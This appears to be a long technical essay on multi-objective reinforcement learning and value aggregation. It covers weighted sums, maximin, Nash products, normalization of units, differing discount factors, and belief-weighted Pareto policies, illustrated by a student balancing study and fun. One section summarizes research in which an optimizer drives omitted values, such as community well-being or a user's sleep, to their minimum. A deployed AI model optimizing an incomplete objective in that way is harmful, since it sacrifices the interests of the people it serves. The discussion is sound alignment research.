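A coin toss shows why. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), with enjoyment listed first and progress second. A toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages 5 on each component, the same as a certain (5, 5). Pareto indifference therefore requires the student to value the toss and the certain (5, 5) equally. Expected utility requires the toss to be worth the average of its two outcomes, so (5, 5) must be worth exactly halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only a weighted sum satisfies all these requirements.

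The theorem allows component values to have diminishing returns. If a fourth hour of television adds little to the student's enjoyment, her enjoyment score can flatten out after the third. A weighted sum does rule out interaction between components, such as caring more about progress in a week that has already been fun. The theorem also permits negative weights. Pitis allows them so that a group can count a sociopath's wish for something as a reason against it, and a person might want to treat a craving the same way. Excluding negative weights requires assuming that an improvement on every component is always an improvement overall.

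All the components must use the same probabilities. This fails if the student judges tonight's fun on the assumption that she will catch up tomorrow, but judges her exam progress on the assumption that she won't. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) finds that when a machine serves two people with different beliefs, the weights have to shift over time towards the person whose beliefs better predicted what happened. When the beliefs are the same, a policy with full memory is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if an agent violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition only slightly, its rule must still be close to a weighted sum.

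### An option that no weights select

In a variant where the compromise is a little worse, the student can spend the week before the exam watching the series, for rewards of (10, 0), or studying, for (0, 10). Doing some of each gives her (4, 4), because switching back and forth wastes time.

With a weight of w on enjoyment, these score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the compromise never scores highest. It is still Pareto-optimal, and a student who wanted to pass without a miserable week might well choose it.

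Two simple rules do select the compromise. Maximin scores each option by its lowest component, so the compromise gets 4 and the others get 0. The product rule multiplies the components, so the compromise gets 16 and the others get 0.

On a graph, (4, 4) lies in a dent below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Vamplew and colleagues call such dents concave regions of the frontier of Pareto-optimal options, and point out that no linear weighting favours the options inside them. However, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, use "concave" for the opposite shape, a frontier that bulges outward, where weighted sums work well.

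### Expected totals or actual outcomes?

If the student tosses a coin to decide between a week of watching and a week of studying, she gets (5, 5) on average, which beats the compromise on both components. But she never gets (5, 5) in any one week, because she either has fun and fails to prepare or prepares and has no fun.

Whether the toss is better depends on when the machine applies its rule. Let G be the list of totals from one actual run, u the rule, and E the average over everything that could happen. The machine can maximize either

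u(E[G]) or E[u(G)].

Under scalarised expected returns, u(E[G]), the learner averages each component and then applies the rule, so with maximin the toss scores 5 and the learner prefers it to the compromise. Under expected scalarised returns, E[u(G)], the learner applies the rule to each possible outcome and then averages, so the toss scores 0 and the learner prefers the compromise. The two criteria are equivalent for a weighted sum, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes.

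Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one policy's expected totals are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, yet its combined score is zero in every episode. They recommend scoring expected totals when an agent will use a policy many times and the returns accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient who is weighing a cure against its side effects and cares about her own outcome, not the average over all patients. The student has one exam, so she is more like the patient.

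Even then, one has to decide what period an outcome covers. Suppose she has two weeks, and watches in one and studies in the other. Scored over the fortnight, she gets (10, 10), which maximin scores as 10. Two weeks of compromise give (8, 8), which scores 8. But if the machine applies maximin to each week separately and adds the results, alternating scores 0 + 0 = 0 and compromising scores 4 + 4 = 8. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats this as a third criterion, in which every step is a separate trade-off. It suits desires such as hunger, because a week of feasting can't make up for a week of fasting, but is less suited to a student's desire for fun, because she can usually make up for a dull week later.

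Harsanyi's theorem implies that an agent using maximin must break one of his assumptions. If the agent scores expected totals, it gives 0 to (10, 0) and 0 to (0, 10) but 5 to a coin toss between them, which breaks the rules of expected utility. If it scores actual outcomes, it follows those rules but breaks Pareto indifference, because it gives 5 to a certain (5, 5) and 0 to the toss, although both have the same expected value on each component. For a person who wants some balance in her actual life, Pareto indifference seems easier to give up, because averaging each component separately doesn't show whether good results on the two occur together.

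Scoring actual outcomes makes learning harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. Hayes and colleagues explain that scores from a non-linear rule generally can't be split up this way. The student should study after a week of (10, 0) and watch after a week of (0, 10), even if she is in the same room with the same books. The learner therefore has to include a running total of each reward in the state.

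### Thresholds, constraints and curves

Researchers have proposed many other rules, and the table applies several of them to the student's week. Higher scores are better for every rule in the table except the Chebyshev rule, which measures distance from an ideal, so lower scores are better.

| Rule | Watch (10, 0) | Study (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) | Coin toss, expected totals | Coin toss, actual outcomes |
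|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Thresholds reached, set at 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Soft maximin | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

**Thresholds.** The learner sets a minimum cᵢ for each component and counts how many components satisfy Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ, where Jᵢ is the expected total for component i. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formally defines this rule and three others. The result is very sensitive to the thresholds. If both rise from 4 to 5, the compromise meets neither and drops to last place. Exceeding a threshold adds nothing, so with both thresholds at 4, (4, 4) ties with (9, 9).

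Under **lexicographic order**, the learner ranks options by the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. If progress comes first, the student studies all week, and would do so even if the compromise offered 9.9 of progress and 1,000 of enjoyment. A milder version counts progress only up to a threshold. With a threshold of 4, studying and the compromise tie on progress, so the student chooses the compromise because it offers more enjoyment.

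**Constraints.** The learner maximizes J₁ subject to J₂ ≥ c. If it maximizes enjoyment while requiring at least 4 for progress, it picks the compromise from the three plans. In Skalse and Abate's version, if nothing meets the requirement, the learner gets as close as possible, which makes this method the same as the milder lexicographic rule. But if the requirement applies to expected totals, the learner can get more enjoyment on average by choosing between plans at random. A 60% chance of watching all week and a 40% chance of studying all week gives an average of (6, 4), so a machine that only had to meet the average could leave the student with a 60% chance of doing no work.

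**Chebyshev scalarization.** This rule compares each option with an ideal point z, usually the best available score on each component, and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ).

Here the ideal is (10, 10). The compromise is 6 short on both components, while watching is 10 short on progress. The compromise wins whenever the weight on enjoyment is between 0.375 and 0.625. Unlike a weighted sum, the rule can select options in a dent, given suitable weights. It also takes the student's priorities into account, which plain maximin doesn't.

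**The Nash product.** John Nash proposed this rule for two people who are bargaining. It maximizes

(J₁ − d₁)(J₂ − d₂),

where d is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Inside one person it is unclear what failing to agree would mean. Perhaps the student spends the week worrying and neither studies nor enjoys herself. The answer matters a lot. With d at (0, 0), the compromise wins by 16 to 0. If failure would instead leave her at −10 on both components, watching and studying each score 20 × 10 = 200 and the compromise scores 14 × 14 = 196, so it loses.

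**Soft maximin.** Smith and colleagues wanted a rule that protects the worst-off component without ignoring the others. Their most successful version transforms each component x by

f(x) = ln(cx + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−cx) otherwise,

and adds up the results, with c as a scaling factor. The logarithm gives diminishing returns to gains, and the exponential makes large losses extremely costly. With c at 1, a loss of 3 on one component counts as about −19, and it would take a gain of roughly 194 million on the other to make up for it. That may suit a machine that must avoid serious harm, but few students would give up so much for three points of progress.

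### How the soft rule performed

Smith and colleagues tested their rule on simulated machines in four small grid worlds. In one, the machine delivers bottles and may break some on the way. In another, it can take a shortcut through doors but should close them behind it. Each world has a performance reward for doing the job and an alignment reward that penalizes side effects. They compared their rule with an earlier method that uses a threshold.

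After 5,000 episodes of training, both methods performed about equally well, but they differed more while learning. The researchers also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100 to test whether the methods depended on the rewards' scale. The table gives some of the average scores during learning, with the soft rule first and the threshold method second.

| World | Original scales | Performance × 100 | Alignment × 100 |
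|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 5.38 / 2.04 | −4.33 / −0.21 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.98 / 2.06 |
| Pushing a box | 11.06 / 10.91 | 10.86 / 9.90 | 2.97 / 10.67 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 27.11 / 27.41 | 16.39 / 17.02 |

The soft rule has its clearest advantage with breakable bottles, where mistakes are permanent. It also works well when the performance reward is 100 times larger, but does badly in two of the worlds when the penalty is 100 times larger. This may be because, in the formula, multiplying a gain by 100 inside the logarithm adds at most 4.6 to its transformed value, while multiplying a loss by 100 inside the exponential can make its transformed value extremely large.

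These results provide little evidence about whether the rule suits human values. The final score is itself a weighted sum, in which the researchers chose to make one unit of the penalty worth 10 to 50 units of performance. A different weighting could change the ranking. There were also only two components, and Smith and colleagues expect a strict maximin rule to work poorly with dozens, because almost any action makes something worse and doing nothing would usually score best. They suggest that a machine should ask a person for help when its non-linear rule rules out what a plain sum would choose and the machine has no other usable plan.

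### Finding the good options first

A machine can also put off the choice of rule and let the student pick from the Pareto-optimal policies.

In the original evening scores, watching the series gives (4, 0) and studying gives (1, 5). She can fill 30 evenings in over a billion ways, but if we ignore delay, only the number of evenings she watches affects the totals. If she watches on n evenings, she gets 30 + 3n of enjoyment and 150 − 5n of progress. All 31 possible totals are Pareto-optimal.

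A weighted sum is a poor way to choose how the student splits her 30 evenings. If the weight on enjoyment is below the tipping point of 0.625, it selects studying every evening, and if the weight is above that, it selects watching the series every evening. At exactly 0.625, all splits score equally. Maximin selects 15 evenings of each, which gives (75, 75). The Nash product with d at zero selects 10 evenings of the series and 20 of study, which gives (60, 100). Most students would want some mixture, so a weighted sum can describe them only if the enjoyment component includes getting tired of the series.

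The number of policies the machine has to keep depends on which rules the student might use. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a coverage set as a set of optimal policies for all possible utility functions, the rules that combine the components. The all-study and all-series policies are enough if she will only use weighted sums, but the machine may need all 31 policies if she might use a curved rule.

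Larger problems have too many policies to list, so Zhang, Xiong and Zhang train a small set instead. Their algorithm assigns each run of experience to the policy that would score highest under the current weights, then updates each policy using only the runs assigned to it. On a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, this improved on the best earlier method by 4.3%. The number of policies needed depends on the problem. In a simple test problem, the average error in representing the optimal policies as mixtures fell from 0.186 with 3 policies to almost zero with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, it fell from 0.443 with 3 policies but was still 0.231 with 15. The method mainly handles weighted sums, which would give no reason to keep the student's (4, 4) compromise.

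### The problem of units

Any rule that compares components needs them to be on comparable scales, but the components don't determine how their scales compare. In expected utility theory, multiplying all of a person's utilities by 10 changes none of her choices between gambles. So even if one component perfectly represents her desire for enjoyment, its size relative to the component for progress is still undetermined.

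In a weighted sum, changing a reward's units has the same effect as changing its weight, as it did when we scored progress out of 50. Maximin depends on units just as much, although its lack of weights makes it look neutral. If each evening of study counts as 2.5 points of progress instead of 5, maximin selects 8 evenings of the series instead of 15. The Nash product still selects 10, because halving one component halves every product and leaves their order the same. However, its choice depends on where zero is set. If the student resets the zero for enjoyment to the 30 points she would get by studying every night, the product selects 15 evenings of the series.

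Engineers usually deal with differences in units by normalizing, or rescaling each component according to some standard. Every standard treats something as equally important across components.

| Method | What it treats as equal | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score the worst option 0 and the best 1 | The gap between worst and best | One extreme option shrinks all the other differences |
| Divide by the standard deviation | Typical variation | It magnifies trivial differences in a component that hardly varies |
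| Make the average distance from zero equal to 1 | Typical size of gains and losses | The zero point may be arbitrary |
| Divide by the effect of a reference action | That action's effect on each component | Another reference action gives different weights |
| Ask the person what she would trade | Amounts she says she would exchange | She may not know |

Among the 31 timetables, enjoyment ranges from 30 to 120. If the list also included a holiday worth 210, the range would double, and each evening of the series would count for half as much, even if the student had no intention of going on the holiday. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar weakness, because the standard deviation depends on which situations the machine has encountered.

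Smith and colleagues propose the third method, partly because it keeps gains positive and losses negative, which their curve requires. They have not tested it. They also mention earlier work that used the penalty for some mild action as the unit.

A practical alternative is to decide which trade-offs should be impossible and set the weights to rule them out. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for a system that searches for information to answer questions. Its answer score and search score both run from 0 to 1, and the search score has a weight of 0.25. Better searching can then raise one answer above another of similar quality, but it can never raise a completely wrong answer above a perfect one. Before training, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs to see how often each would reverse the ranking of two answers. A machine could similarly show the student which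 of her past decisions each weighting would have changed.

No normalization can show how much she cares about each reward, because enjoyment and progress can vary by equal amounts without mattering equally to her. Asking for her exchange rate between them makes that judgement explicit, even if her answer is rough.

### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". They saw methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a reward vector with one entry. They also argue that animals have no single overriding objective. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, company and sex, and even its appetite for salt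 depends on signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood. This is good evidence that brains keep rewards separate, but it doesn't show that no single number could produce the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward based solely on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a given rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Such a reward therefore can't reproduce the rankings given by maximin, lexicographic order, threshold counts or constraints, apart from degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets.

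Their result depends on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If the reward only has to make one policy the best, it can do so for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

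The conditions that Bowling and colleagues set for one reward to be enough begin with four axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to find them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
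- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but it can't change which is better. A goal can be expressed as a single reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if it satisfies all five.

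Constraints can break independence. Suppose the student wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that her expected progress is at least 4. She prefers the compromise to watching because watching fails the requirement. If each option is combined with an equal chance of studying, the compromise becomes (2, 7) and watching becomes (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the requirement, and the one with watching gives more enjoyment, so her preference reverses.

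The same goal violates continuity. She ranks the compromise first, studying second, and watching last. But any gamble between the compromise and watching has expected progress below 4, however small the chance of watching, so no such gamble is as good as studying.

Bowling and colleagues use a different example for risk. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose either 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it chooses 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, so that its total is always 1. Its preference about the future then depends on the first result, which violates the time axiom. Including that result in the state fixes the problem.

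That remedy settles much of the dispute. If a goal satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, one can always define a single reward as the change in the value of the whole history so far. Suppose the goal is to apply maximin to the student's actual totals over two weeks. A first week of watching gives totals of (10, 0) and a reward of 0. Studying in the second week brings the totals to (10, 10), which raises the minimum from 0 to 10 and earns a reward of 10. A single reward is enough here, although the machine still has to track both totals to calculate it. But when a goal applies a non-linear rule to expected totals, remembering the past doesn't help, because the goal isn't an expected utility. Silver and colleagues could reply that such goals are irrational, and the example of the coin toss that leaves a student unprepared for her exam gives that reply some support.

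The time axiom also matters when the components have different discount factors, because then even a weighted sum may not be expressible as a single ordinary reward.

### What happens to a value that is left out

All of these rules combine the components on a list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine's list is incomplete. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value it can't fall below.

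They prove that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and improve its score.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If it optimizes only revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, and someone who checked the results early would think the system was working. Utility then falls to about 14 as diversity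 and well-being drop to zero.

The loss can also be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this happens when the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains on the listed attributes can't keep making up for the growing losses. In the recommender example, limited resources cap every gain, so if well-being could fall without limit, no amount of revenue would compensate.

Suppose the student's machine scores enjoyment and exam progress but not sleep. It can find more hours for both by cutting her sleep, and no weights on enjoyment and progress will prevent this. Maximin and a loss-averse curve won't prevent it either, because they protect only the components being scored. Smith and colleagues suggest that using several objectives, none of which can dominate, may reduce the harm from optimizing an imperfect measure. That may be true for the values being scored, but it doesn't protect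 values that are left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The machine's objective can account for the whole state, for example by penalizing changes to things it leaves out, or the person can revise the list at regular intervals as she sees what is being lost. In theory, both can leave her better off than she started, but she must either limit the machine's effects in advance or notice the loss in time.

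Sleep doesn't fit the model perfectly, because a tired student learns less. A machine that optimized only for her enjoyment and her exam would therefore let her sleep, but only as much as those two required.

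## What goes wrong when the rewards discount the future differently?

A weighted sum is simplest when all the components share one discount factor, but the student may discount her desires differently. A fun evening next month matters little to her now, but an hour of study next month matters almost as much as an hour tonight. Pitis shows that a learner that adds two such rewards, each consistent on its own, can make a sensible plan every morning and never carry it out.

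### A plan that never starts

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day, forever. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5 on a component with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns a reward of 0.3 on a component with a discount factor of 0.9. Both components have a weight of 1, so a plan's value is the sum of its two discounted totals.

| Plan | Total for play | Total for work | Value |
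|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth only 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, and work is worth more on every later day too. So the agent plays, intending to start work tomorrow. But the next day it compares 0.5 with 0.3 again, so it plays every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

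This agent models a naive procrastinator. A sophisticated student who foresaw the problem would do no better unless she could commit herself in advance, because today's choice doesn't affect what she can do tomorrow. Playing today is worth 0.2 more than working, whatever she expects to do later.

One response is to accept the inconsistency and look for an equilibrium, a rule that the decision-maker on any given day wouldn't gain by breaking if later ones follow it. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) does this for a company whose shareholders have different discount rates. But an equilibrium can still be very bad. In the procrastination example, the only one that ignores the past is to play every day.

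### Why no single discount factor works

With one reward, a constant discount factor is enough to keep preferences consistent, and Skalse and Abate note that every other form of discounting can produce reversals. With two rewards, constant factors aren't enough. Pitis proves that no method of combining the components can meet all of these conditions:

- Harsanyi's assumptions: every component and the overall preference follow the rules of expected utility, and plans that tie on every component tie overall (Pareto indifference).
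- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers one plan to another for the time after a given action, it still prefers that plan once it has taken the action. This applies to each component and to the overall preference.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any set of consistent components, including conflicting ones with different discount factors.
- Sensitivity: every component can affect the overall preference, so no weight is zero.

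Pitis treats the last two as technical conditions. The procrastinating agent violates dynamic consistency, and the theorem implies that any method that replaces the agent's must violate at least one item on the list.

The proof compares two ways of calculating the same quantity. Suppose the agent will take a certain action today and is comparing two futures that would follow it. Let D₁ be how much better one future is for play, and D₂ how much better it is for work, both measured from tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is a weighted sum, and each component discounts its own future, so today the difference is worth

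w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

But if the overall preference is dynamically consistent, it must have a discount factor γ of its own, and the same difference is worth

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

A combined discount factor γ must give the correct value today for the difference between any two futures. If two futures are equally good for work but differ by 2 for play, that difference is worth 1 today, so γ must be 0.5. If they are equally good for play but differ by 2 for work, the difference is worth 1.8 today, so γ must be 0.9. The combined discount factor would have to equal both individual ones, so it exists only if they are the same.

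To guarantee that such pairs exist, Pitis chooses between two plans at random, setting the odds so that one component is indifferent between the mixture and a third plan. The theorem therefore needs three plans, none of them a mixture of the other two. A compromise factor such as 0.7 fails both tests. Letting γ vary with the state and action doesn't help either, because the argument applies separately to each state and action.

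The example also violates the time axiom, which Bowling and colleagues require of any goal that a single reward can express. Playing once and then working is worth 3.20, while always working is worth 3.00. If a day of work is added before both plans, the first is worth 2.98 and the second is still worth 3.00. The preference reverses, which is not allowed under the axiom.

### Weights that change with each step

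Under the theorem, the weights must be the same in every situation. Pitis avoids this by letting them depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each component's weight by that component's discount factor.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Work from now on | Play once more, then work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
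| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.43 | 2.31 |

The agent plays on the first day. On the second, working is worth 2.70 and playing again is worth 2.68, so it starts work as planned. These values are those of the first day's plans, 3.20 and 3.18, minus the 0.5 the agent has already received from playing, so it ranks its remaining options as it did when it made the plan. A person who behaved like this would be resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense.

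Only the ratio between the weights matters for these choices, so a designer has to choose an overall discount factor separately. If that factor is 0.9, the repaired reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 on the first day to 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The agent can do the same thing in the same room and receive a different reward, because the repaired reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the past.

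No single ordinary reward could replace the sum of these two. With a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, there is always a best policy that doesn't change over time, which Skalse and Abate call stationary. The example has only one state, and the best plan is to play once and then work forever, so that plan is not stationary. A Markovian reward could at most make it tie with a stationary plan. The student also needed a memory under maximin, because that rule is curved. Here the student needs a memory even though the two ordinary rewards are simply added.

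Fortunately, the agent needs to remember very little. If it had to store everything it had done, the number of possible histories would double every day. Instead, Pitis adds one number per component to the state, starting at 1 and updated by

yᵢ ← yᵢ × γᵢ / γ,

where γ is the overall discount factor. Multiplying each component's starting weight by its number gives its current weight. Once the state includes these numbers, the reward depends only on the present state and action again, and standard learning methods apply.

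Pitis says the repair is needed because the agent must keep track of past play so that it isn't rewarded for repeating it. With constant discount factors, however, the weights depend only on how much time has passed. If the student is ill on Monday and can't play, her weight on play still halves, and the repaired agent would have her work on Tuesday. That is consistent with Monday's plan, in which only Monday's fun was worth having, but it would seem strange to a student who felt she was owed an evening off. To capture that feeling, a modeller would need a component that depends on how long ago she last rested.

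### Should the first day's preferences decide everything?

After ten steps, the repaired agent's weight on play, relative to work, has fallen to about 1/357 of its starting value. Suppose a concert that day scores 50 for play, a hundred times as much as usual. The agent stays at home and works, because the concert now counts for only 0.14 against 0.3 for work. On the day, the student would overwhelmingly prefer to go, but the agent is still following the preferences she had when it started.

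Pitis traces this problem to a 1978 result by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, which shows that under mild conditions, dynamic consistency makes the first period's preferences decisive in every later period. This is worse for a machine that serves someone for years than for a student planning a month, because people's desires change as well as their patience.

One response is to treat each day's self as a separate person and give each a positive weight. But if there are infinitely many days and the weights have a finite total, the selves up to some day hold nearly all the weight, so an early group of selves controls the choice instead of one. Another response is to ignore the date and choose the fixed policy that does best on average, which in the example is to work every day. This rule misses an improvement that no self would object to. Playing on the first day would raise the first self's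 value from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering the later selves' values, since they don't count earlier rewards.

Pitis suggests two compromises. Both rely on the first day's self caring little about the distant future. To that self, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth 3.09, which is more than always working is worth, whatever happens after that.

Under N-step commitment, the agent follows the repaired weights but resets them every N steps. In the example, it plays once every N days. From the first day's point of view, playing every 30 days is worth 3.19 and playing every 10 days is worth 3.04, but playing every 7 days is worth 2.93, which is less than never playing.

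Historical discounting lets the old preferences fade gradually. At each step, the agent mixes the inherited number with a fresh one:

yᵢ ← η(yᵢ × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η)wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the component's weight according to the current day's preferences, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the past keeps. With η at 1 this is the full repair, and with η at 0 every day starts afresh. If η is 0.95 and the overall discount factor is 0.9, the relative weight on play settles at about 0.11 instead of shrinking towards zero. An ordinary day of play then counts for 0.05 and loses to work, while the concert counts for more than 5 and wins easily.

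Pitis tests historical discounting on a version in which the agent's preferences change. Over the first ten steps, it gradually shifts from wanting constant play to wanting occasional play. The reward for occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and is given only if the agent hasn't played recently.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
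| 0.50 | plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.90, the first day's self gets 97% of the best possible value, and the later selves get their occasional play after about two weeks. We can't identify the best setting from the table, because the last column measures only what the first self loses, not how much the later selves gain from a lower η. The student might reasonably want a high η in the month before an exam and a much lower one for plans that cover her whole twenties.

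### Work since the theorem

Peitler and Schlag (2024) propose a different compromise in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. They rescale each party's utility so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then add the scores. They apply this to groups and to the well-being of a single person whose preferences change over time. They object to two standard ways of judging such a person's choices. The Pareto criterion often can't rank the options, and using only her long-run preferences can recommend an option that all her selves like less than another option.

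The procrastination example can test equal treatment. Suppose each day's self is a party and values only what happens from that day on. All the selves then have the same range of values, so rescaling leaves them with equal weights. On the second day, playing gains 0.2 for that day's self and loses 0.02 for the first day's self, so the agent plays. Playing on the third day still gives a total gain of 0.06. From the fourth day on, the losses to earlier selves outweigh the current self's gain, and the agent works forever. Equal weights therefore produce three days of play instead of one, but earlier selves still overrule later ones, because the number of earlier selves who want today's self to work grows by one every day.

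Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, build on Pitis's result by asking how hard it is to find the best plan. Their agent serves several people, although the same calculation applies to components within one person. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million in the year they did it and earn each $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these values, in millions:

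| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait exactly two years. They receive identical rewards, so the delay comes entirely from their different patience. An agent that can't count the years can't follow this plan. The best it can do is to choose at random each year. Expanding with probability 1/4 gives about 13.67. (The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but its total matches a 1/4 probability of expanding.)

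The agent needs no memory beyond a step counter. Bahmani and colleagues prove that after a limited number of steps, it can follow the most patient party's best plan forever, using the others' preferences only to break ties, because any advantage to a less patient party shrinks faster than the most patient party's loss. Their algorithm finds that long-run plan, works out how long it could be worth departing from it, and then solves the early steps backwards from the end. It runs in a reasonable time unless two discount factors are extremely close together. The best plan without a counter can be worse, and finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve all large cases efficiently.

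This makes the repair practical, but it doesn't answer the objection about the first day, because the agent still maximizes the total calculated at the start. In the long run, the agent pursues the reward that discounts the future least and uses the others only to break ties. The student would end up arranging her life around exams, however much she also wanted to enjoy it.

Economists have found other ways to avoid related impossibility results. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes one by Millner and Heal, who require only that the planner be consistent over time, and another by Feng and Ke, who modify the Pareto condition. Pitis's repair is closest to Millner and Heal's approach, since it keeps the agent consistent while letting its weights depend on the date. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) still lists differences in time preference among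 the open challenges for machines that serve several people, and notes that accounting for the past may require different ways of extending the state.

### When the components hold different beliefs

Weights can also shift because the parties expect different things to happen. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, although neither cares about the colour.

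The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then sees. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by each person's own beliefs, exactly when it follows this kind of rule from some pair of starting weights.

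They also tested the rule in a small grid world with two goals. One party wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the machine set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success had multiplied the second party's relative weight by 0.8, leaving it at 17% of its starting value. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight immediately dropped to zero.

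This rule has the same form as Pitis's repair, and the two coincide if we read a discount factor as the probability that there will be a next day. A component with a factor of 0.5 then corresponds to a belief that the world has an even chance of ending tonight. When the next day arrives, the rule multiplies that component's weight by 0.5 and the more patient component's by 0.9.

The rule is a doubtful fit for the parts of one mind, because it assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. *Servant of Many Masters*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this assumption critical, because people who learn of a disagreement would normally revise their beliefs to some extent. The student's desires share the same eyes and memory, so there is even less reason for their beliefs to keep differing.

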